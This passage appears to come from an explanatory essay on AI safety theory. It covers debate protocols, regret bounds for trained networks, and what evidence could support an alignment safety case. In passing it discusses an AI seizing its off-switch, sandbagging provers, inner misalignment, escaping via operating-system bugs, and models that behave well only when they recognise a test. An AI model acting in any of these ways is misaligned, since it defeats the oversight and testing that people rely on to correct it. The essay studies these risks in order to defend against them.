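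Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore require that the honest strategy run in polynomial time and win even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. In one of their protocols, debating a computation that takes a million steps and a thousand memory cells requires about 20 million steps from each honest debater and about 20,000 from the verifier, ignoring constant factors. The number of questions to a human judge does not grow with the size of the computation. The approach only works if the debaters can write out the whole argument in a form that careful human analysis could check.

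*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate that doesn't require writing everything out. The prover splits a claim into $q$ subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each possible combination of answers. The prover earns reward by identifying a subclaim whose probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a human judge can settle a small question. If one of five subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 20 percent chance of being false. The prover then can't earn much by disputing any of these numbers.

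The proof constructs the estimator with online gradient descent, a standard low-regret algorithm, so that the prover can hardly tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. The estimator's computation includes a factor of $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, which is about 164,000 for five subclaims and 10.7 billion for ten.

The protocol also gives a measurable test of success. Let $d$ be the depth of the debate, and let $\rho$ now measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the subclaims' probabilities. Against a good enough estimator, the prover's average payoff is at most its share of correct answers divided by $\rho^{d+1}$, plus a small error $\eta$. With $\rho = 2$, $d = 3$ and $\eta = 0.001$, a payoff of 0.06 means the prover is right at least 94 percent of the time. If every honest argument is too sensitive to small changes, an honest prover can't earn this much. The protocol then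 rejects true claims as well as false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

These theorems describe the best strategies in a game. It is less certain that training would find those strategies, and Buhl and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Do the theorems apply to trained neural networks?

Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on recent examples. This method has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, but for neural networks it isn't. Christiano still expects a similar bound. He argues that if gradient descent misses the best network, this handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right benchmark is the best model it can find. Anyone proposing an alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't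 much harder to find than an unaligned one. He admits that his argument is heuristic.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, Kosoy makes the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over environments drawn from the prior, and it vanishes if the average per round goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. Kosoy claims that deep reinforcement learning also satisfies such bounds, but that theorists don't yet know how to describe the prior or the rate. Some theorems about three-layer networks are an early lead.

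The word "natural" is essential to this claim, because an agent that always presses button A has zero Bayesian regret for a prior that contains only environments where A is best. As shown earlier, if the average regret is at most $R$, the regret in an environment of probability $p$ may still be as large as $R/p$. Without a description of the prior, we can't calculate $p$ for the environment in which the system will operate. If the claim is true, it explains why deep learning works, but it doesn't yet let us calculate the risk in any deployment.

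In the body of the same post, Kosoy acknowledges this gap, saying that little is provable about deep Q-learning, a method that combines neural networks with estimates of future reward, because theorists understand deep learning so poorly. In Petillo (2023), *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy adds that a network sometimes provably can't learn to imitate another network, although networks often succeed on real problems. The real world presumably has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has described the class of hypotheses that networks learn.

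Byrnes has a different doubt, that Kosoy's argument is suspiciously easy. As he describes it, an AI won't seize control of its off-switch because doing so would score badly, and the regret bound rules out bad scores. Kosoy compares the argument to cryptography, where a security proof covers every possible attack without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. Such theorems take a lot of work to prove, and so would the regret bound.

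Byrnes replies that the proof may be impossible without addressing the dangers directly. He expects that an AI able to invent new concepts will have to choose its own thoughts, set itself subgoals and learn which lines of thinking are useful. Such a system might pursue goals other than its training objective, a failure known as inner misalignment. He argues that nobody can prove a regret bound for the system until designers solve that problem. Kosoy agrees that learning involves choosing thoughts and is trying to formalise this, but thinks inner misalignment comes from harmful hypotheses in the prior. They disagree mainly about whether a general theory of learning can cover these dangers or each needs its own solution.

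A regret bound also covers only what the AI does through its intended output channel, so it would not apply if the AI exploited a bug in its operating system. According to Byrnes, Kosoy suggests running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists further ways a model with low training loss can still act unsafely. The inputs may change, an adversary may supply the worst possible prompt, or human oversight may fail. An adversarial regret bound covers changing inputs, but only on average.

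### Evidence that would count

For neural networks, the most useful evidence would be a description of the prior and of how fast regret grows that accurately predicts measured regret. Researchers could test it on tasks where they know the best policy. If regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, doubling the horizon should increase it by about 41 percent. A larger increase would refute the prediction, while a match would support it only for tasks like those tested.

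For debate, Buhl and colleagues suggest continuing to train the estimator while the prover's policy stays fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the prover probably wasn't holding back. Researchers could also build models that hold back on purpose and check whether their methods detect it. They could run trial debates in mathematics to measure how often human judges reward correct answers, but people may be worse judges of questions that nobody can verify.

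The proofs need checking as well. The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras reduced the risk of such errors for one of their results by formalising its main theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Tests of the finished system can support a claim that its error rate is low, but not that it is tiny. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $\epsilon$, testers need about $3/\epsilon$ independent trials without an error. That is 3,000 trials for a rate of 0.001 and 3 million for one in a million. The trials must also resemble deployment, and a model that recognises tests can behave well during them and badly elsewhere.

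*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for justifying a system after it is developed, whereas safety engineers in other industries maintain a safety case throughout a system's life. Maintaining a guarantee based on low regret would mean measuring the loss during deployment, setting in advance the loss at which operators stop the system, and checking that retraining happens every $k$ steps.
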